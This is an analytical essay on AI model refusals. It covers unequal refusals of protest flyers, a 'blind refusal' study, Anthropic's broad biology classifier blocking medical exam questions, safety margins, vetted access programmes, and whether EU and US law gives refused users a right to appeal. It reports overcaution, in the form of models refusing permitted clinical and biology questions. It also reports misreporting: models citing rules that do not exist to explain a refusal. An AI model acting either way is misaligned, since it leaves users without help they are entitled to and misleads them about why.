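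Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly. It refused to write a flyer against Xi on the grounds that it didn't produce protest flyers or attack specific world leaders, but it wrote every flyer requested against the leaders of the five permissive places. As far as the Board could tell, the rules these models cited did not exist.

After a refusal, a model can state a rule that doesn't exist, such as "I can't criticise any world leader", because it writes explanations as it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the conversation. That explanation is plausible whatever caused the refusal. Training can make a model likely to refuse a certain kind of request without giving it a rule to look up. If a separate classifier blocked the request, the model may have no information about why.

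The notice a platform sends after removing a post is different. It can be vague or wrong, but the platform can record which rule its reviewer or classifier applied and report that. Mittal's study found a similar gap between models' stated rules and their behavior. The Board's examples are more troubling for users, because someone who believes the explanation will think everyone gets the same refusal and see no reason to complain of unequal treatment.

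A stated reason can still suggest something to test. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning included criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch for almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings. A tester could repeat one of these requests and add that the flyer is for a lawful protest in Brisbane. If the model then complies, the location probably mattered, but if it still refuses, something else may be responsible. Comparing responses to requests that differ in one fact gives much better evidence than asking the model why it refused.

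The comparison has to include several attempts at the same prompt, because the results can vary. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five requests for a flyer against Xi. If every attempt had a 60% chance of refusal, a user who tried three times would have about a 78% chance of getting a flyer (1 − 0.6³). A user who believed the supposed rule would probably stop after the first refusal.

### Requests to get round unjust rules

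Sometimes the user does want to break a rule, but the rule is bad or the user has a good reason. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar studied such requests in *Blind Refusal* (2026). Their examples include a tenant who wants to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families, and a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. They call a refusal "blind" if the model declines without considering whether the rule deserves to be followed.

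The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests involving 19 kinds of authority, from governments and armies to landlords and clubs. In some control cases, the rule was fair and a good model should refuse. In the others, there was one of four reasons to break it:

- the authority had no right to impose the rule;
- the content of the rule was unjust or absurd;
- someone was applying a reasonable rule unfairly;
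- the rule was valid and fairly applied, but the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

Automated checks removed cases where the injustice was debatable or where the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining cases, and each accepted 98%. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each answer gave practical help, refused outright or deflected, for instance by offering sympathy or suggesting a complaint.

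Models helped in 24.6% of 19,430 responses to requests about bad rules or justified exceptions, compared with 4.2% of control cases, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. They helped least often when a valid rule deserved an exception (22.7%) and most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%).

Many of the requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as ways around a security system. But models also failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that didn't call for such information, so the danger can't fully explain the failures.

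The models differed widely here too. GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests that deserved help. Grok-4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok-4 is more permissive and no more discriminating, but that depends on the measure. The gap between its two rates is 24.5 percentage points, slightly larger than the average of about 20. In relative terms it does much worse, because it was less than twice as likely to help with deserving requests as with requests to evade fair rules, while the average model was almost six times as likely.

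The 75.4% figure is not a rate of wrongful refusals. It counts an answer as a failure if it explains how to challenge a rule legally but not how to evade it, and for some users that may be the better advice. The request also gives only one side of the dispute. A tenant's account of a landlord may be incomplete, and the request doesn't include the lease. Most importantly, the researchers decided which rules deserved to be broken, and a developer's policy may not permit help in all those cases.

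Developers may not want models to make such decisions at all. OpenAI explains in its account of the Model Spec why it doesn't train models to judge for themselves what is good for society, and deciding whether a government is legitimate comes close to that. A developer can avoid much of the problem by writing exceptions for recognisable situations, as Meta did for breast cancer. One such exception could cover a journalist who needs to protect a source from a censor.

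The study also reports that models discussed the user's reason in 57.5% of the deserving cases and usually refused anyway. This suggests that some models understand an exception but don't act on it. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too often credited models with discussing the reason.

### Should private developers follow a free-expression standard?

The strongest argument for a free-expression standard is that many products now rely on a few companies' models. If a model refuses requests for political criticism, the writing tools, search services and office software built on it may refuse them too, and users may never learn where the refusals come from. Social media companies can sometimes comply with a repressive law by blocking a post only in the country that passed it, but if a developer trains a model to avoid a subject the law bans, the model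 may avoid it everywhere.

The Oversight Board bases its argument on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, all companies should respect human rights and look for ways to do so when national laws conflict with those rights. The Board wants developers to disclose government requests that affect their models, publish a policy for responding to those requests, and tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer.

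The case against applying the standard is serious. A developer that declines to write a flyer hasn't stopped anyone from writing or publishing one, and users can turn to another model. In the Board's test, two of the ten models never refused. The developer also has a stronger claim to editorial freedom than a platform does, because its own system would write the criticism. A government that forced a company to produce political material could threaten free expression. The standard was also developed for speech, so it is a poor guide when an answer would give someone a dangerous ability.

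It is also unclear who would apply the standard. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) describes the Board as one corporation's experiment in self-regulation. The Board's experience with human-rights law doesn't give it authority over other corporations.

These objections are good reasons not to impose a general legal duty to answer. They are much weaker as objections to a voluntary standard for flyers, satire, translation and other expression, particularly for companies that already promise objectivity or even-handedness. Under such a standard, a developer could still refuse all protest flyers if it said so and treated every leader alike, but it could not refuse requests to criticize particular rulers because they have the power to punish critics.

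The Board's human-rights test gives a reasonable result when applied to the Thai flyer. Shielding a king from criticism is not a legitimate aim for a refusal, though keeping the user out of prison could be. A warning about Thai law would help protect the user and leave the decision to them, so refusing to write the flyer goes further than necessary.

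## How can a model's safeguards admit legitimate medical and scientific requests?

Refusing to write a protest flyer prevents very little harm, but answering some biology questions could help someone make a weapon. To avoid giving that help, Anthropic has also blocked a great many harmless questions. Its model Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented example, because outside researchers measured what it refused and Anthropic later explained how it had loosened the rules.

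### A launch with almost all biology blocked

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and as Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 came with classifiers that check requests and answers. When these classifiers detected biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answered instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

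Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic widened the block because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because the new model was good enough at science to help them. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

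Anthropic expected the block to frustrate legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier. Programmers and lawyers therefore got the model in June, though biologists got weaker answers. That seems reasonable for a few weeks, but it gets harder to defend the longer it lasts.

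The fallback makes a wrongful block much less harmful. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the model scores about the same as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers trigger, so a blocked user still gets roughly the best answer that was available before June. Users also see a notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model's limits on AI research were hidden at first, and that Anthropic agreed to make them visible after a day of criticism.

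Users can trigger a fallback without typing anything about biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier chats. Companies that connect to the model through its programming interface (API) must set up the fallback themselves, or a blocked request stops.

### The safety margin

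A classifier lets fewer dangerous requests through if it also blocks requests that only slightly resemble them. Anthropic calls this zone of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which covers the cybersecurity classifiers, says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The biology classifier also had a wide margin. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, so they are wrongful refusals even though the company knew they would happen.

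The margin also protects against people who trick the classifier. Most tricks work only for a narrow kind of request, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches harmless material.

However, a developer under pressure will tend to widen its safety margin. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model offline until 1 July. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government had intervened after one reported bypass, and it is unlikely to do the same over wrongly flagged requests, even if thousands of programmers complain.

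### Why rare harm makes exceptions costly

Even a good classifier can block many harmless requests. In a hypothetical example, users send 1,000,000 biology queries, of which 10 are dangerous. The classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks about 10,000 harmless queries, or more than 1,100 for each dangerous one it catches.

The table compares this classifier with a stricter and a looser one.

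| Classifier | Dangerous queries caught | Harmless queries blocked | Harmless blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks almost all biology | 10 of 10 | 900,000 (90%) | 90,000 |
| Wide margin | 9 of 10 | 10,000 (1%) | 1,111 |
| Narrow margin | 8 of 10 | 1,500 (0.15%) | 188 |

Moving from the wide margin to the narrow one spares 8,500 people a wrongful block but lets one more dangerous query through. If one in 10,000 missed queries leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people, that extra miss causes one death on average. Giving 8,500 people a somewhat better answer probably doesn't justify that.

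The result changes if blocked users get no answer at all. If one in 5,000 of them then overlooks a fatal but treatable illness, the wide margin leads to 1.7 deaths and prevents one. A wide margin is therefore much easier to justify when there is a good fallback. Mistakes about social media posts rarely put lives at risk, which is one reason an exception for breast cancer pictures doesn't need a wide margin.

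Because dangerous requests are rare, it is also hard to measure how many a safeguard misses. A developer can sample blocked requests and count how many were harmless. But if only one or two of nearly a million allowed requests are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would almost never include one. The developer has to write dangerous test requests instead, and real attackers may send different ones.

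### What Fable 5 refused in medical tests

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured the refusals in July, before Anthropic revised the classifier. They asked Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 questions from eight medical benchmarks, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
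|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Likely rare diseases, given a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Short answers about images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, given a research abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Answers to US medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Answers to specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | The same, with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |

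The paper says Fable 5 refused questions on five of the eight benchmarks, but its figures show refusals on six. Fable 5 refused nothing on the other two, which use radiology images. The other three models refused almost nothing, except that Opus 4.8 refused 7% of one set of radiology questions.

The refused questions weren't especially hard. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 of the MedQA questions, and all three other models got 215 of those right. The Claude app automatically falls back to Opus 4.8, which got 95% of the whole set right, so a medical student using the app would usually have got a correct answer anyway. The researchers used the API and saw no sign of a fallback in any of the 1,945 refusals. They thought this contradicted Anthropic's description, but API users probably have to switch the fallback on.

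SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a similar effect in tests of skills relevant to biological risk, where some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse to answer. Readers need to know how the testers counted refusals to interpret such scores.

#### The patterns

On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. Fable 5 therefore refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the others. On MedXpertQA's image questions, basic science made up 62.5% of refusals and 13.6% of the baseline. Many of the refused image questions described a patient but were about topics such as antibody structure or how a drug binds to a receptor.

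The classifier was probably working as Anthropic intended. Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back, and exam questions about physiology are biology. The basic-science questions probably looked more like biology than the questions about which scan to order. The result surprised Okonkwo and colleagues because Anthropic's example of a dangerous request concerned the design of viruses, and because Anthropic had said that its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. But that figure covers sessions of all kinds, including programming, so it is weak evidence of how often the classifiers block medical questions.

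The refusals on RareBench are harder to explain. The prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system helping a specialist physician, but Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. When the researchers removed this description and retried the refused cases, Fable 5 answered only 104 (9.3%).

The paper also reports that refusals depended on the disease. The rate was 99.7% in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, but 48.8% in one where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, which can't be right, since Fable 5 refused all but seven cases under that prompt. The rates fit the second run, where the refusals add up to exactly 1,011 out of 1,115.

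In the second collection, about half of the refused cases got an answer on the second try. Removing the clinical description may therefore have helped a lot with some diseases, although the paper concludes that rewording is unreliable. These answers could also have been due to chance, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. Fable 5 answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and refused the other.

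The researchers rejected three other explanations: signs of a fatal disease, the length of the symptom list, and whether the symptoms were about biological mechanisms. Two of the three tests had little chance of detecting an effect because they compared refusal rates that were all close to 100%. The researchers found no pattern for PathVQA.

### How Anthropic revised the classifier

Anthropic announced a new biology classifier on 7 August. It describes the work in this order:

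1. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules that separates blocked material from allowed material, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Staff produced new training data based on the revised rules.
4. They retrained the classifier on this data.
5. They checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad purposes) while allowing more harmless requests.

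The third step is what Meta's breast cancer exception lacked. Anthropic turned its written exceptions into examples, so the classifier could learn them.

The new exceptions cover requests such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and Anthropic expected health professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. The exceptions depend on what users ask for, so users don't have to prove who they are. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

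In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining fallbacks are wrongful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes the same improvement as 85% fewer blocks on *harmless* requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions could both be true if nearly all the original fallbacks were on such requests.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the rules, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, or the share of dangerous ones that it misses. Anthropic has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed rulebook would help people disguise dangerous requests. But it could publish the exceptions for everyday medicine without much risk, along with an estimate of wrongful blocks. On its help page, the company says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false positive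 rates, and gives this as a reason for charging users for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. Since users pay for these blocks even when they are wrongful, they have a fair claim to see the rate.

Outsiders also can't easily check how dangerous the model would be without the block. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, points out that the company disclosed no third-party assessment of those risks, although it had given outside reviewers a version of the model to assess some other risks.

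Later versions kept the same division. Fable 5.1 still sent life-science research questions to Opus models. By November 2026, Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2, whose safeguards also intervene on some tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research, so the safeguards made little difference there. But it gives no biology fallback rate for Fable 5.2, and the test scores don't help much in estimating that rate because they cover many sciences.

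### Checking a claimed context

Exceptions based on the content of a request can't help a virologist, whose ordinary work involves requests that look like the ones the classifier should block. To admit these requests, a developer needs evidence about who is asking and why.

#### The user's word

People are known to misuse models by giving false context, and a claim of context can make a request more suspicious. Suppose 20% of the harmless users in the earlier example mention a profession, and 8 of the 10 dangerous users do so because they expect a refusal otherwise. Then 8 of the roughly 200,000 people who mention a profession are dangerous, or 4 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 among all users.

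A developer can still accept the user's word where a lie would do little damage. For dangerous subjects, it's safer to verify the user's claim outside the model, because models differ in how readily they believe people. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

#### The operator's description

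Many people use a model through a product built by another company, the operator. The operator can tell the model in standing instructions that, for example, its users are pharmacists at a particular hospital. This is better evidence than a user's claim if the hospital checks staff logins, and the developer can close the hospital's account if the description is false. But until someone checks it, the description is also an unverified claim, and a careless operator may let anyone use the product.

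The benchmark study doesn't show whether such a description would have helped with Fable 5, because the researchers put the clinical role in the user's message and sent no operator instructions. Anthropic's help page says the classifiers check every user request and mentions no exemption for medical services.

#### Vetted access

In a trusted access programme, the developer checks applicants before giving them a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how it enlarged the second in October. OpenAI describes its scheme in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

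| | Anthropic, life sciences | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI, life sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Life-science professionals | Qualifying security professionals and teams | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement |
| How to apply | Through the programme | Online, for one of three levels of access | Through an OpenAI account representative |
| Checks | Vetting; developed with the US government | Vetting; applicants choose the level that suits their work | Biosafety and security controls, intended use |
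| What changes | Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research | Fewer blocks on cybersecurity work | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| What stays | Safeguards in all other areas | Depends on the level | Blocks on weaponization and other acute risks; monitoring |

OpenAI is clearer about what it checks, while Anthropic's route is open to people without an account representative. The three levels in the cyber programme are a good idea for biology too. A team that studies antibiotic resistance doesn't need the same access as one that works with dangerous viruses, so a developer could approve the first team with fewer checks.

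Biologists have waited longer than security teams for access. Anthropic already had a group of vetted cybersecurity users when it launched Mythos 5 in June, and it promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. *Expanding support for scientists*, which Anthropic published in August, reports the first life-science participants. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, the company was inviting life-science researchers to apply.

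Proof of a profession isn't enough for the most dangerous work. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) put the number of such cases at five. This doesn't prove that there was a weapons programme, but a check of credentials alone might have approved all five. OpenAI is therefore right to consider the intended use as well as the institution.

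Developers can also keep checking users after approving them. By default, Anthropic stores traffic from Mythos models for 30 days so that safety monitoring can detect attacks spread over many requests. Storing this traffic may be a problem for hospitals with confidential patient data. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data on the customer's infrastructure instead.

### Who is left out

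OpenAI's scheme excludes independent researchers and small laboratories that have no service agreement. Anthropic at first restricted access to US organisations, which excluded scientists in countries where a dangerous outbreak might begin. Even researchers Anthropic has already verified don't automatically get access. Its discounted plan for scientists requires a principal investigator (the head of a research group) at an academic or nonprofit institution, but in August, members in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models.

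Neither kind of exception fully covers clinicians. A nurse's question about a patient's overdose is a clinical question, which the August revision was meant to allow, but also a toxicology question, which still triggers the fallback. The nurse is also unlikely to apply to a programme designed for research and development.

A lighter check would make more sense for someone like this nurse. The hospital could confirm that the user is on its clinical staff, and the developer could then allow questions about treating poisonings while blocking ones about making poisons. The nurse wouldn't have to send the developer a licence or describe a research project. A clinic without its own AI product could use a shared login service run by a professional body.

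## What can a refused user do today?

If a classifier blocks the nurse's question about an overdose, the nurse can reword it, try another model or send feedback, but none of these obliges the developer to reconsider the block. If the developer closed the nurse's account instead, the nurse could submit an appeal form, and someone would probably read it.

### After a single refusal

What the user learns depends on whether a separate classifier or the model itself refused. In its troubleshooting guide for vetted security users, OpenAI distinguishes safety messages, which appear when its systems block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals in which the model replies but declines to help. A company can show a standard notice when a classifier blocks a request, but when the model declines, the user has only the model's explanation, which may cite a rule that doesn't exist, as happened with the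 protest flyers.

Claude users who see a fallback notice can switch back to the original model and retry. The classifier may trigger again while the original message is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic blocks some requests without a fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic is also refining its classifiers with "account trust signals", which might help the nurse, but it doesn't explain what these are.

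Companies that use Claude through the API get a little more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal normally comes with a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", and a short explanation, such as that the request "could enable cyber harm". Both fields are empty if the refusal fits no named category. When they are filled in, the customer learns which subject caused the problem but not which rule the request broke or which words triggered the classifier.

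In June 2026, Anthropic explained why it had at first hidden some of Fable 5's limits, in a post that frb1 shared as *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the company has to make it more robust, which for now means blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic still concluded that hiding the limits had been the wrong trade-off. That seems right, since users can't contest a refusal they don't know about.

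Claude users can complain about a block by pressing a feedback button. Anthropic uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but doesn't promise to reply or to reconsider the request. In the June post, Anthropic also told API customers to file a "safeguard appeal form". It said the purpose of all these reports was to tune the classifiers, although the form's name suggests that someone decides an appeal. Anthropic's help page on appeals covers account bans, organisations on hold and warnings, but doesn't mention appealing a single refusal.

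In an email that a recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) invited security professionals it had already vetted to escalate suspected mistakes through a form, and promised that staff "will review the specific block". This seems to be the closest thing to an appeal against a single refusal that any large developer offers. But Anthropic set no deadline in the email and didn't promise to tell users the result. By contrast, applicants to the same trusted access programme should hear back within seven business days, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

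OpenAI runs an extra automated check on some requests about cybersecurity or biology. According to its help page for GPT-5.6, the answer continues if it passes the check, and otherwise the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". During the check, the user may be able to retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI also suggests narrowing a blocked request, for example by leaving out unnecessary laboratory procedures, but warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

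OpenAI adds that these messages don't by themselves mean it has found a violation of its policies. This may reassure the nurse, but it also leaves no finding to appeal. Many risky-looking requests in a short time can still trigger extra checks on everything a user asks, including unrelated questions, and pressing thumbs-down doesn't immediately remove those checks. People whose clearly harmless or authorised requests are blocked repeatedly, not just once, can contact OpenAI's support team with the exact message, the time and the request's ID number, but OpenAI doesn't promise that support will reconsider the block.

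Google's Gemini and Meta's AI assistant also have thumbs-down buttons, but neither company has to reply when a user presses one. Google's API can report that a safety filter blocked a request, and it lets customers loosen some of the filters. This helps companies that build products on Gemini, but not the people who use those products.

Complaints can go unanswered when a company has no duty to reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles reports of harmful answers and published the results in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and concerned answers the group thought the model should have refused to give, so it is only weak evidence about complaints from people who were refused an answer.

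### Account bans

Both companies handle bans more formally than refusals. A banned Claude user can log in and fill out an appeal form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. An OpenAI user can appeal through a link in the notification email or a separate form, and OpenAI promises to review the appeal and respond. OpenAI said in its report to the EU for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations.

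However, in the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, at least one user reported getting an automated rejection of their appeal. OpenAI's support account had acknowledged that a known issue wrongly deactivated some accounts. The thread doesn't show how often this happens, or whether a person reviewed the appeal before the automated message went out.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the enforcement actions that users can appeal, including closing accounts, issuing warnings, stopping people from sharing content and hiding GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users build). Refusals aren't on the list. The wording is also weaker than on the page about bans, since OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" a decision.

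Anthropic publishes figures for bans and appeals. The table combines the January 2026 version of its *System Trust and Reporting* with the July version. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

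Bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at nearly the same pace, so there were about 3.5 appeals per 100 bans in both periods. But appeals were about three times as likely to succeed in 2026. Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have made more mistakes while banning far more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Some of the 2026 reversals may also stem from bans or appeals made in 2025.

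These numbers count accounts, not requests, so they don't measure single refusals. A user whom Claude refuses 50 times but Anthropic never bans doesn't appear in the table. Many of the banned users may never have been refused, since Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country. If Anthropic reverses a ban, it has decided that the user should have an account, not that Claude should have answered a particular question.

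OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, doesn't allow a comparison, because its figures for the first half of 2026 cover government requests for user data and reports of child abuse material, but not bans or appeals. OpenAI does report complaints from EU users, in separate spreadsheets that the DSA requires.

### Does the Digital Services Act cover refusals?

The *Digital Services Act* (DSA) gives social media users three rights that a refused user might want: a statement of reasons (Article 17), an internal complaint (Article 20) and an outside review (Article 21). The rights that apply depend on the kind of service. Article 17 is among the rules for hosting services, while Articles 20 and 21 are among the additional rules for online platforms.

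A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. Under Article 17, it must give a user a statement of reasons when it restricts them because that information is illegal or breaks its terms. These restrictions include removing or demoting content, suspending all or part of the service, and closing an account. The statement must set out the facts, the rule relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision.

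An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public. Article 20 requires it to accept complaints about such decisions for free for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, so the platform can't leave them entirely to machines. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

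These rules fit a refused answer badly because they protect information that the user provided, and the missing answer would have come from the model. The user's best argument is that the prompt counts as their information, and that the developer judged it against its terms and withheld part of the service. But it is hard to call one refusal a suspension of the service when the user can still get answers to other prompts. The argument is weaker still if a fallback model answers instead.

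Even if the argument succeeded, the user would get only a statement of reasons under Article 17. A private chat doesn't spread anything to the public, so Articles 20 and 21 probably wouldn't apply. The table gives the likely position for several decisions. The details could change once courts interpret the rules for chatbots.

| Decision | Reasons under Article 17 | Complaint and outside review under Articles 20 and 21 |
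|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes a user's GPT from its public store | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI disables a link to a chat that the user has shared | Yes | Probably, if anyone can open the link |
| A developer bans an account over the content of private chats | Probably | Uncertain, because the chats weren't public |
| A model refuses a request in a private chat | Probably not | Very unlikely |

The developers' reports are consistent with this. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. It describes Claude's training and the classifiers that check prompts as protections for parts of the service the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does include the ordinary ChatGPT interface, but says only that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article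 20. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's 2024 report described account terminations and moderation of particular features, such as shared links. Both companies benefit from a narrow reading of the DSA, but its text seems to support them on refusals.

Article 12 of the DSA requires online intermediaries to give EU users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, its contact point is an AI chat interface, and users can also telephone. A refused user could use either to complain, but Article 12 doesn't require OpenAI to change its decision.

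### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 159 million at the time, and OpenAI has since reported 185.6 million for the six months through September.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT can do this, although it often answers without searching. In a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

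OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, as European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains. It must:

- assess the systemic risks that arise from the service, including risks to fundamental rights and civic debate, and take steps to reduce them;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- set up a compliance team that is separate from its other operations;
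- give regulators and approved researchers access to data;
- publish a record of the advertisements it shows.

None of these duties gives an individual user a right to appeal. Articles 20 and 21 give users the rights to complain and to seek outside review, but they cover online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. On the same day, it designated Reddit as a very large online platform. Reddit users can challenge the removal of a post under those articles, but they could do so before the designation too, because the articles aren't limited to the largest platforms.

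The designation could still help refused users as a group. Suppose ChatGPT refused to explain criticism of some governments but not others. OpenAI might have to treat this as a risk to free expression and reduce it. Approved researchers could also ask for data to measure the problem. That could do more good than a few successful appeals, but a student who needed the explanation for an essay still wouldn't get a ruling on the refusal or an answer to the question.

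#### How far does it reach the chat function?

The Commission's phrase "hybrid service" can be read in several ways. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. On a narrow reading based on Snapchat, the new duties would cover ChatGPT only when it searches the web. OpenAI's user figures fit this reading because they count only people who use search.

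A wider reading relies on Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from the designated service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function can arguably be treated as such a system. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to cover the underlying model, because its training and design affect the answers people get from a search.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, argued that regulators should classify chatbots by what they do, and that ChatGPT's search function is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to personalise results. If so, Article 17 would apply to it. But storing feedback seems a weak reason to call a search function a host, and a single refusal would still have to count as one of the restrictions in Article 17.

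The wider reading of Article 34 makes more sense for refusals, because a model that has learned to avoid a subject may avoid it whether or not it searches first. The narrow reading would also be awkward because ChatGPT can search automatically. Two users could ask about the same protest and get the same refusal, but only the one whose question triggered a search would be using the regulated part of the service. However, even the widest reading extends only OpenAI's duty to manage risks and doesn't give users a way to appeal.

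### The EU AI Act and US state laws

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. They can ask the organisation what role the system played. A chatbot that declines to write a poem or explain a drug dose isn't making that kind of decision about the user, so Article 86 doesn't cover the refusal.

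US state laws seem not to cover refusals, for similar reasons. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, provided for an appeal, with human review where feasible, but only against "consequential" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest social media platforms to let users appeal the removal of their posts. It covers services where users post for other users, so it is a poor fit for a private conversation with a chatbot.

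## What would an appeal against a refusal require?

Current law probably gives a refused user no right to an appeal, so a developer would have to offer one voluntarily. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability as a property that lets affected people challenge a system's decisions and influence the outcome or how the system decides in future. A feedback button may improve later decisions, but it does not change the refusal the user reported.

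Suppose a nurse is treating an adult who has swallowed too many paracetamol tablets. The nurse pastes part of the patient's notes into a chat and asks how much of the drug is likely to damage the liver. The developer's policy forbids helping anyone poison a person but allows clinical questions. A classifier detects that the question is about harmful doses and blocks it. A less capable model then answers with general advice to consult a doctor.

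### Notice and reasons

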